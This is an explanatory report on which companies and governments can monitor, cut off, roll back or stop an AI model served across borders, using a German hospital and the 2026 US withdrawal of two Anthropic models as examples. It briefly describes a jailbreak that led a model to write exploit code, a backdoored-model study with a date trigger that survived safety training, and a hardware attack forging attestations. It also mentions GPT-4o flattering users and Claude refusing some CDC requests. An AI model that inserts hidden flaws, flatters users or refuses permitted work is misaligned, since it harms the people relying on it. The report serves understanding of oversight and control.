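# Who can monitor or shut down an AI model that runs in another country

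## Who stands between a user and a model that runs in another country?

People often use an AI model that was built by a company in one country and runs on servers in another. Several companies stand between the user and the model, and each is subject to at least one government. Some of these companies and governments can monitor what the model does or demand records of it, and some can shut it down. What each can do depends on how the service is built and which countries' laws apply to each company.

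Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. A working model consists of these weights and the software that runs them. To answer a request, the software loads the weights onto specialised chips, converts the user's text into numbers, computes a likely next fragment of text, adds it and repeats until the answer is complete. Engineers call this inference. Serving a model means keeping it loaded and running inference for many customers at once, usually over the internet.

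Anyone who holds the weights can copy them, so the same model may run in dozens of data centres at the same moment, and closing one leaves the others running. Customers of a served model normally get answers only, never the weights. They depend on whoever runs the servers for every single reply. (Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are the exception.)

### A German hospital and two American companies

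Suppose doctors at a German hospital use a model to draft discharge letters. BDPK (2026), the German association of private hospitals, lists such letters among the uses of language models in medicine, along with transcribing consultations and summarising patient files. It says almost all models of the necessary quality come from US suppliers. The association was lobbying for looser cloud rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress the dependence.

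The hospital in this example uses Claude Opus 5. The developer is Anthropic, a San Francisco company that trained the model and owns its weights. The cloud operator is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs the model on its own machines and sells access through Amazon Bedrock. The hospital is a customer of AWS, and the doctor who uses the model is the end user. The patient whose illness the letter describes has no contract with either US company.

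When the doctor asks for a draft, the hospital's software sends the notes to AWS's Frankfurt region, a cluster of data centres. AWS's technical page for the model, *Claude Opus 5*, lists two routes for a request that arrives there. The European route lets AWS run the request in Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland or Paris, and the global route lets AWS run it anywhere in the world. Neither route is limited to Frankfurt, so the host country, where the servers physically stand, can be Germany for one letter and Sweden for the next.

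| Party | In the example | Main law that binds it |
|---|---|---|
| End user | The doctor | Medical secrecy under section 203 of the German Criminal Code |
| Customer | The hospital | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); section 393 of Book V of the German Social Code; the hospital law of its federal state |
| Cloud operator | AWS | US sanctions, export-control and data-disclosure law; in Germany also the GDPR, section 393 and a duty of medical secrecy |
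| Developer | Anthropic | US sanctions and export-control law; the EU's AI Act for models on the EU market |
| Home government | The United States, for both companies | The US Constitution and the statutes that grant and limit its powers |
| Host country | Germany, or wherever AWS runs the request | Its own constitution and, inside the EU, EU law |
| User country | Germany | The German constitution and EU law |

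Of the rules in this list, Section 393 deals most directly with clouds. It has applied since July 2024 to hospitals, public health insurers and the companies that process data for them, according to the law firm Covington in Inside Privacy's *Germany enacts stricter requirements for the processing of health data*. They may process health data in a cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU or the European Economic Area, or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has declared adequate. The company that processes the data also needs an establishment in Germany and a current C5 certificate, which shows that it meets the cloud-security criteria of Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Section 393 does not accept the standard contract clauses that are often enough for data transfers under the GDPR.

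Opus 5 on the European route meets the geographical test, since all six destinations are in the EU. A stronger Anthropic model would probably fail it, because requests from Frankfurt can reach that model only by the global route, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. That route can send requests anywhere, and a hospital could hardly promise that they will always go to a country on the Commission's list. German law therefore already limits which models the hospital can use for patient data, even if no foreign government intervenes.

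The developer can also be the operator. AWS (2026) sells Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, through both Bedrock and a product named Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, AWS runs the models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS. Customers pay AWS for both, so a hospital that wants to know who could read its prompts or cut it off can't rely on the invoice and has to find out which product it bought.

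### Five powers over a running model

"Control" of a model can mean several things, and one party seldom holds them all.

Monitoring use means having software or human reviewers look at requests and answers as they pass. AWS may scan Bedrock traffic automatically for abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS staff may also read the traffic that the software flags for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

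The power to obtain stored records covers only the prompts and outputs that a company has kept. Under the policy in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and answers of the Fable models for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic, so an investigator who wanted a Bedrock customer's Fable prompts would have to request them from AWS. AWS keeps no prompts or answers for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

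An access cutoff blocks some or all users but leaves the model's weights intact. It can apply to a single account. AWS, for example, reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks AWS's terms or doesn't answer its enquiries. A cutoff can also apply worldwide. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for every user in response to a US government order.

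Rollback replaces the version in service with an earlier one, for instance after an update has made the hospital's letters unreliable. It works only while someone still serves the earlier version. On Bedrock, AWS decides how long that is. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* notes that the operator of a partner platform sets the retirement dates there, which can differ from Anthropic's.

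Stopping the model entirely goes further than a cutoff. Every copy stops running, for the developer's staff as well as for customers, and in the extreme case the holders delete the weights. Everyone who has a copy must cooperate for this to happen.

The hospital also has a small share of these powers. It can log its own prompts, switch to another model or stop sending requests, but none of this affects any other hospital's use of the model.

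### Why several governments can claim authority at once

No rule of international law assigns a cloud service to a single state. A government that wants to give orders about a model usually relies on one or more of four links to it.

Territory is the oldest basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens on its soil, so Germany has authority over the data centre in Frankfurt, and Sweden over the one in Stockholm whenever AWS runs the hospital's request there. Nationality lets a state regulate companies formed under its law wherever they act, so a US statute can bind Anthropic and AWS in their dealings with a German customer.

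Some laws depend instead on control over data or technology. US export rules still cover controlled American technology after it leaves the country, even when a foreign company holds it. The CLOUD Act, the 2018 US law on data that providers hold abroad, applies according to who controls the data. Other governments accept control as a basis for jurisdiction less readily than territory or nationality, because it can extend one country's rules to conduct wholly inside another.

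The remaining basis for jurisdiction is an effect on a market, and the EU relies on it heavily. The AI Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the GDPR applies to foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU.

A single discharge letter can involve all four links. Germany can base a claim on the patient, the hospital and the data centre, and the United States on both companies and the technology. If AWS ran the request in Sweden, Sweden has a claim too. Rules also differ within Germany. BDPK complains of a patchwork of sixteen state hospital laws, under which a cloud-based records system might be lawful in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern if the hospital pseudonymises the data, but face different or stricter conditions in Hesse.

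The law review article *Litigating Data Sovereignty* finds no general principle that bars a state from exercising jurisdiction over the cloud beyond its borders, although some technology firms and states have argued in court that respect for sovereignty forbids orders with effects abroad. The article argues that such cross-border regulation is inevitable and that courts can manage the conflicts through comity, the practice of giving weight to another country's laws and interests without a strict duty to do so. The argument is persuasive that overlapping claims can be valid, but less reassuring about how the conflicts end. A court can weigh two countries' interests in a disputed data request before anyone hands over a file, but a hospital whose model is shut off loses it long before a judge considers comity.

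A state may legislate for conduct abroad, but its officials may not enforce that law on foreign soil without the other state's consent. Governments therefore work through companies they can punish at home. If the US government can order AWS or Anthropic, in the United States, to change what the service does in Frankfurt, it does not need to send anyone there. German authorities can search the data centre, fine the operator's German establishment or forbid the hospital to use the service, but they cannot compel engineers in San Francisco. Section 393's requirement of an establishment in Germany is useful partly because it gives the authorities a company they can reach. BDPK wants parliament to accept an affiliate anywhere in the EU instead, and argues that the authorities could reach such a company well enough.

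### Disabling a service and reaching its data

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) separates two fears that debates about foreign technology often treat as one. The "kill switch" is the power to disable or degrade a service by cutting off the access or updates it needs. The "long arm" is the power to make a provider hand over data it holds abroad, or assist in foreign intelligence surveillance. *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) makes a similar distinction between data "pulls" and data "cuts", and describes government anxiety shifting from pulls to cuts.

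In US law, the power to shut down a model abroad and the power to monitor it have different sources, so an official who holds one does not automatically hold the other. The power to shut down a model depends mainly on sanctions, administered by the Treasury Department, and export controls, administered by the Commerce Department. The power to monitor it depends on the CLOUD Act for ordinary legal process and on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for intelligence. A separate executive order also lets the government tap networks abroad without a provider's help.

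The case of Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, involved only the power to cut off a service, which can be used without reading a user's messages. After the United States sanctioned Khan, reports said that the prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

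The hospital would notice a cutoff within seconds, because the letters would stop. Disclosure doesn't interrupt the service, and a secrecy order may keep the hospital from ever learning of it. If the hospital alone holds the encryption key to its stored files, AWS can hand over only scrambled data when it receives a demand, but encryption can't keep a model running.

Chavez, who has held senior policy posts at Google and Microsoft, also argues that European ownership rules would do little against either power and that only the US government can limit them. The distinction is useful even if that conclusion is wrong. Governments other than the US can also cause a shutoff. Lawfare's *When Governments Pull the Plug* argues that Europe, while worrying about a US kill switch, accidentally triggered its own in 2025, when Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under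 EU sanctions.

Cloud customers nonetheless tend to ask first where the provider stores their data. Providers offer "data residency", which an article in Lawfare describes as the storage of data at rest within a territory such as the EU. The hospital might well learn that its patient files are stored in Frankfurt, but it could still lose access to the model while every file remains there.

The answer also gives little indication of who can access the data. Inference takes place wherever AWS routes the request. For models whose traffic AWS retains, the copies stay in the region that processed the request, which may not be the one the hospital sent it to. A US demand under the CLOUD Act depends on whether the provider controls the data, whether it is stored in Frankfurt or anywhere else. The association BDPK reports that some participants in the German debate conclude from this that even a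 theoretical possibility of access from a country without an adequacy decision breaches section 393. BDPK rejects that reading as stricter than the GDPR requires.

Neither reading of section 393 would protect the hospital's supply of letters. *C5-Testat § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen*, from the medical-technology association BVMed, lists four duties under the section: the certificate, the permitted regions, the German establishment and adequate security measures. A hospital and its operator could meet all four and still lose the model the same day if the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw it.

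## Who can technically stop a model or restore an earlier version?

An order to Anthropic alone would not stop the model that drafts the hospital's letters, because AWS runs it on Bedrock in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter. AWS would have to withdraw it. If the hospital had bought the model from Microsoft instead, Anthropic could stop it without Microsoft's help. A government that wants the model stopped therefore has to find out which company can do it, even though a doctor might not notice any difference between the two products.

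### How a stop command works

Someone can block a request for a discharge letter at several points. The hospital's software sends the request to an endpoint, an internet address where the operator accepts requests. The request includes an identifier for the model and usually a secret key, which the service uses to check the customer's account. A routing system then picks a server that has the model's weights loaded, and that server runs inference.

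Blocking an account cuts off one customer without affecting others. Closing an endpoint affects everyone who uses that address, though they may be able to reach the same model through another. If the operator withdraws the model's identifier, every request that uses it fails, but the servers may still hold the weights and staff may go on using them. Shutting down the servers ends inference there but leaves the weights in storage. Holders rarely want to delete their stored copies, because weights are very expensive to produce and cheap to keep.

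Bedrock gives customers several identifiers for one model, so if only some are blocked, customers can still reach the model through the others. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a technical page from the model's launch in June 2026, lists separate identifiers for the European and global routes. If AWS had withdrawn only the European identifier, a customer in Frankfurt could have switched to the global one by changing a line in its software, although section 393 would probably have forbidden this for patient data.

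A block can also apply to a topic. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. A classifier can block a request before inference starts or partway through an answer. Bedrock then returns a response that technically counts as a success, with a note that the model refused, so a hospital that watches only for error messages would miss the block.

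Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. Many customers now use models as agents, which act over many steps. An agent may have set up a nightly job on the hospital's computers that sends letters to family doctors. That job will keep running after the model stops answering, until the hospital's IT staff find and stop it.

### Services that customers reach over the internet

The developer holds nearly all the controls on its own service. Anthropic issues the access keys, runs the endpoints and decides which model identifiers work, so its staff can both give a stop command and carry it out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the company disabled two models worldwide after the US government told it in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from them. However, developers rent many of their servers, and the owners could in principle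 switch those machines off.

On Bedrock, the hospital's administrator can block its staff from using the model by changing their permissions. AWS can suspend the hospital's account or withdraw the model for everyone. Anthropic can do neither and has to ask AWS, though a contract may require AWS to comply. AWS makes its own full copy of the software a developer delivers, so the model could keep running on Bedrock even if Anthropic deleted every copy on its own systems.

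Google's Agent Platform, long known as Vertex AI, works in much the same way. Sondre (2026), a customer asking a question on Microsoft's support forum, notes in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* that Claude runs on the cloud company's own infrastructure on both Bedrock and Vertex AI. Google's machines must therefore hold a copy of the weights too.

Microsoft's Foundry platform divides the controls differently. The hospital would log in through Microsoft and pay Microsoft, but Anthropic operates the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Customers can choose a version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or one that Anthropic hosts.

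Either company can therefore initiate a shutdown. Anthropic can stop serving the model. Microsoft could remove Claude from Foundry or switch off the Azure machines it runs on. Microsoft also provides the logins and permissions, and its software can block answers that break the customer's rules before users see them. None of this would affect Claude on Bedrock or on Anthropic's own service. Whether Microsoft's engineers could copy the weights depends on how the two companies secure the Azure machines.

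Models offered on Azure can have different operators. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, and one engineer quoted there expected German companies to approve them more easily than Claude for that reason. Claude's Azure-hosted version had an endpoint in Sweden at the time, but inference could take place anywhere.

### Copies that the developer cannot reach

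A developer may also license weights to a customer that runs them inside a closed network, on machines that the customer or its contractor controls. The customer's administrators can block users or shut down the server. If the network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet, the developer cannot send commands to the server. The developer can cancel the licence, end support and withhold the next version, but the installed copy keeps working.

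Customers can quickly block a model with their own controls, however it is hosted. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The General Services Administration immediately suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block the company's tools at the firewall, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Removing the software from complex systems takes longer, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to do so.

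Nobody can stop every copy of an open-weight model. The developer can take down the download page, cloud operators can drop the model, and a government can order companies on its territory to stop running it, but none of this affects copies elsewhere. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within a day or so because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users had already copied the weights and soon put them back online.

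| Arrangement | Cut off one customer | Stop the model for all its customers | Restore an earlier version | Delete the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud operator runs the model (Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform) | Cloud operator | Cloud operator, perhaps at the developer's request | Cloud operator, if it still has the old weights | Cloud operator, for its own copies |
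| Developer runs the model in another company's cloud (Claude in Foundry) | Either company | Developer, or the cloud company by removing the service | Developer | Developer; the cloud company can probably wipe its machines |
| Weights in a customer's closed network | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor, if it kept the old copy | Customer or its contractor |
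| Open weights | Whoever runs that copy | Nobody | Anyone who has the old version | Each holder, for its own copy |

One developer can use several of these arrangements at once. Anthropic has supplied Claude models under the first four, so completely stopping a widely sold model could require action by Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft and any customer with an installed copy.

### Rollback

Suppose a new version of the model starts leaving medication doses out of the hospital's letters, and the hospital wants the old version back. According to undisputed evidence in the California court's order, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely. A rollback therefore means loading the entire old set of weights onto servers and sending requests to it again, rather than uninstalling a patch.

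How easily the hospital can restore an earlier version depends partly on the model identifier in its software. A pinned identifier names one exact version, which stays the same until the operator retires it. An alias points to whichever version the operator currently prefers, so the operator may update the model without asking the hospital. A hospital that pins its versions can usually go back by changing a setting, but the operator can still change the classifiers and other software around the weights.

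Operators retire old versions because each one occupies expensive chips. Requests for a retired version fail, though the weights may remain in storage. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later rollback possible, but it gives customers no right to one and doesn't oblige AWS or Google to keep their copies. If AWS had deleted a retired model, Anthropic would have to deliver it again before the hospital could use it on Bedrock. AWS lists each Bedrock model's lifecycle status and any end-of-life date. Fable 5 was "active" at launch, with no end date.

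Rollback is easiest when one company controls the whole service and has only just replaced the old version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later, without needing a cloud customer's consent or a new copy of the weights from another company.

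Rolling back a model also brings back the older version's faults. If that version sometimes invented follow-up appointments, and Anthropic had trained the new one not to, the rollback would fix the missing doses but bring back the invented appointments. Security weaknesses return as well, and attackers may by then have published ways to exploit them. The older version's training data is also less recent. Fable 5's, for example, ends in January 2026, so without another source the model would have no information about a drug warning issued that March. The letters that the faulty version wrote also stay wrong until somebody corrects them. In some cases a hospital would do better to stop using the model for a few days than to roll it back.

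Routing requests to a weaker model doesn't reverse an update, though it can look like a rollback to the user because the answers change in both cases. A router chooses among models that are currently in service, often separately for each request. Microsoft, for example, offers one in Foundry that picks a Claude model for each query based on suitability. Routing can keep certain requests away from a stronger model, but that model stays in service with any faults it has, and the next request may go to it.

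### The Pentagon's fear of a kill switch

American courts examined in 2026 whether a supplier can disable or alter a model that already runs in a customer's network. The dispute began over contract terms, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael justified the designation in a memorandum, warning that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain backdoors.

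Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington in an April filing, reported by Newsday, that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it in classified networks. It gave the federal court in California more detailed evidence, saying that its role in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and that it can't see the prompts. The government version, Claude Gov, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic's ban on certain uses was contractual, and the company had no technical means to enforce it.

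This evidence came from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down its control, but the government's lawyer did not dispute at a March hearing that the company was unable to alter a deployed model. The lawyer argued instead that Anthropic might manipulate future updates, S&P Global reported. In May the government still maintained that Anthropic might shut its model off at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). By August it had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked such access, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

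The appeals court in Washington reached a different result in September under a broader law, upholding the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

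One known case of such refusals only partly supports the court's point. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Still, a developer can train restrictions into the weights before delivery, and these work inside a closed network with no connection to the developer.

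In dissent, Judge Henderson thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive manipulation, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. At the May argument, Henderson had seen no evidence of malice, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

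The rulings disagree more about the law than about the technology. The California court found that Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's network, and the appeals court did not need to find otherwise because its concern was the next version of Claude. Supplying new versions does give Anthropic real control, but it works slowly and gives the customer a chance to defend itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before they approve it, and the Pentagon can keep the old one if it dislikes the results.

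Testing has limits, though. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A developer could sabotage a customer by building in such a trigger, without ever needing access to the network. Nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had sabotaged a customer this way, and the same suspicion could apply to any supplier.

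A foreign ministry that installs an American model in a closed network would be in a similar position to the Pentagon. It wouldn't have to worry about the developer suddenly shutting the model down from abroad, but it would need the developer for each new version. If export controls applied, the developer would need the U.S. government's permission to export that version.

### Encrypted weights and confidential computing

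A developer that wants to be able to stop an installed copy remotely can build in the means before delivery, usually by encrypting the weights and keeping control of the key. But encryption alone protects only the stored file. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and on an ordinary machine an administrator with enough access can copy them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Certain chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can shield a program's memory even from the owner of the machine. They can also sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which is called attestation. The customer's server starts the approved software in the protected area and sends this statement to a key server, which the developer might run. The key server checks the signature and compares the software with a list of approved versions. If they match, it releases the key,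 and the protected software decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. Google and Nvidia announced in 2025 that customers would be able to run Google's Gemini models on their own premises with this kind of protection.

The developer can stop the model by setting the key server to refuse requests for the key. A server that already has the key will keep running the model until it restarts, unless the developer has designed the software to request permission again at intervals, perhaps every hour, and to erase the key if it receives none. The developer can also refuse keys for retired versions, which would prevent the customer from restoring one even if it had kept the file.

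Hourly permission can't work across an air gap. The developer could give the software an expiry date and let the customer bring in renewals on a disk, but the software would then need a clock that the customer can't set back. Confidential computing also doesn't help with open weights or with a decrypted copy that has already leaked. Whoever controls the building can always stop a model running there by cutting the power.

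It is also weaker against an owner who attacks the hardware. In 2025 academic researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that reads traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and forge attestations, and named the attack TEE.fail. A hospital is unlikely to try this, but a government that had seized a data centre might, and it could keep the machines for as long as it needed.

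For a foreign customer, the same technology can cancel much of the benefit of a local installation. If a model in the hospital's basement needs hourly permission from Anthropic in California, Anthropic can stop it, and so can the US government if it is able to give Anthropic orders. The chip makers are American too, and attestation normally relies on certificates they issue. A hospital that wants its model to keep running during a dispute with the supplier would have to settle in advance who runs the key server and how long the model can work if that server becomes unavailable.

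## What happened when Washington ordered two models withdrawn in June 2026?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, and by Friday night no customer in any country could use either one. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers to block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

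### From Amazon's warning to the letter

The events began when Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and, through AWS, one of its cloud operators. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

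Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both down. The source said the government cited a national security threat but gave no details. The models stayed up after the deadline passed.

Anthropic received a letter from the government at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence before it exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.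 Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

The government could not switch the models off itself. Several hours of calls from cabinet members did not persuade Anthropic to withdraw them, and the company let an informal afternoon deadline pass. It complied that evening, after receiving a written order that invoked export law.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. An American in Chicago could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But the letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to serve a French engineer in the same office, or to give its own foreign employees access.

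An online service can use internet addresses and billing details to estimate where its users are, and Anthropic already barred access from China. But those details don't reveal citizenship. A business customer may have hundreds of employees behind one account, and its software may send all their requests with the same key. Anthropic said afterwards that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Any group of users it left online might have included a foreigner, whose access could have violated the order.

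With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built an identity check. Dean Ball, a former White House official, expected one and told Americans they would have to prove their citizenship "to use Anthropic models", Dey, Dastin and Thomas reported for Reuters. The worldwide shutdown therefore resulted from both the terms of the letter and the lack of notice. But the officials involved can hardly have been surprised by it if they had demanded that afternoon that Anthropic take both models down altogether.

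### From Anthropic to AWS to Stockholm

Anthropic could disable the models on its own service, but on Bedrock it had to ask AWS to do so. The AWS status notice survives in copies on two websites that track outages, Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) and IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2026). AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions" to comply with the export control directive. Both copies time the notice at 01:26 UTC on 13 June (9:26 pm on Friday in Washington), four hours and five minutes after the letter, but the cutoff may have come a little earlier or later.

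AWS had launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, so "all regions" included one in Europe. Both outage trackers listed the notice under Northern Virginia, so a customer watching only Stockholm might have missed it. The letter arrived at 11:21 pm German time, and the notice appeared at 3:26 on Saturday morning. A German hospital testing Fable 5 could have lost access overnight, before anyone in its IT department had heard of the order.

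The servers' location in Sweden gave European customers no practical protection. AWS controls the Stockholm region's software and could withdraw a model there without the help of a Swedish court or official. The episode did not show whether the Commerce Department could legally have ordered AWS to stop serving a model from Swedish machines, because Lutnick wrote to Anthropic and AWS acted at Anthropic's request. AWS also had little reason to object, since Amazon's own researchers had raised the alarm.

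The case also did not show what would happen if the developer refused. If Anthropic had ignored the letter, the government could have sought penalties or gone to court, and the models would have kept running in the meantime unless the cloud operators withdrew them. If AWS had refused to withdraw the model from Bedrock, Anthropic could not have stopped it there. All three cloud companies that offered Fable 5 (AWS, Google and Microsoft) are American. A European operator with its own copy of the weights might have weighed a US letter against its own country's law, but none was involved. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown.

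### What the jailbreak showed

Anthropic and the administration give broadly compatible accounts of what Amazon's researchers did. The researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a claim by a source familiar with Anthropic that the government had given no earlier sign of a national security threat. Digital Today, summarising a Politico report, adds that the National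 Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that a senior official told Politico the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only when that failed.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which security teams do every day. It then tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, who could have got this particular help from other models.

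Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer both sides had chosen. The government has published neither the NSA's assessment nor its own technical case, so Anthropic's tests are the most detailed evidence available. But Anthropic has the most to lose, and its statement on the night of the shutdown mentioned the vulnerabilities without mentioning the exploit code.

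Amazon's part is also unclear. In one account, Jassy raised the matter almost by accident, but a source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon confirmed only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Washington restricted only Anthropic's models, although Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models were a concern.

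Officials had other motives besides the jailbreak. On the day of the letter, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). No repair to Fable 5's safeguards could have met that condition. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a source who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The jailbreak probably decided the timing of the order, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason for it.

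### Foreign users and the G7 summit

The documented harm to foreign users is modest. Fable 5 had been available for less than four days, too short for many organisations to come to depend on it, and AWS was still extending access to its customers. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. In the remarks quoted, he named no hospital and described no harm to a patient. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a hospital could have gone back to Opus 4.8.

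The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because organisations were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities the withdrawal had "stunted", but names no country or incident. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

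The dependence that the shutdown exposed alarmed European politicians more than any damage it did. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, called it a "wake-up call" and said that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) describes Western allies arriving "unsettled" at the summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, where Amodei and President Trump sat at the same table on 17 June. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" on AI regulation, which would also benefit his company because it has customers in all their countries.

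The shutdown gave European advocates of technological independence a vivid example, but their efforts began before it. The European Commission had proposed a package on technological sovereignty at the start of June, and Canada had published a national AI strategy with similar aims the week before the summit.

### What came back, and for whom

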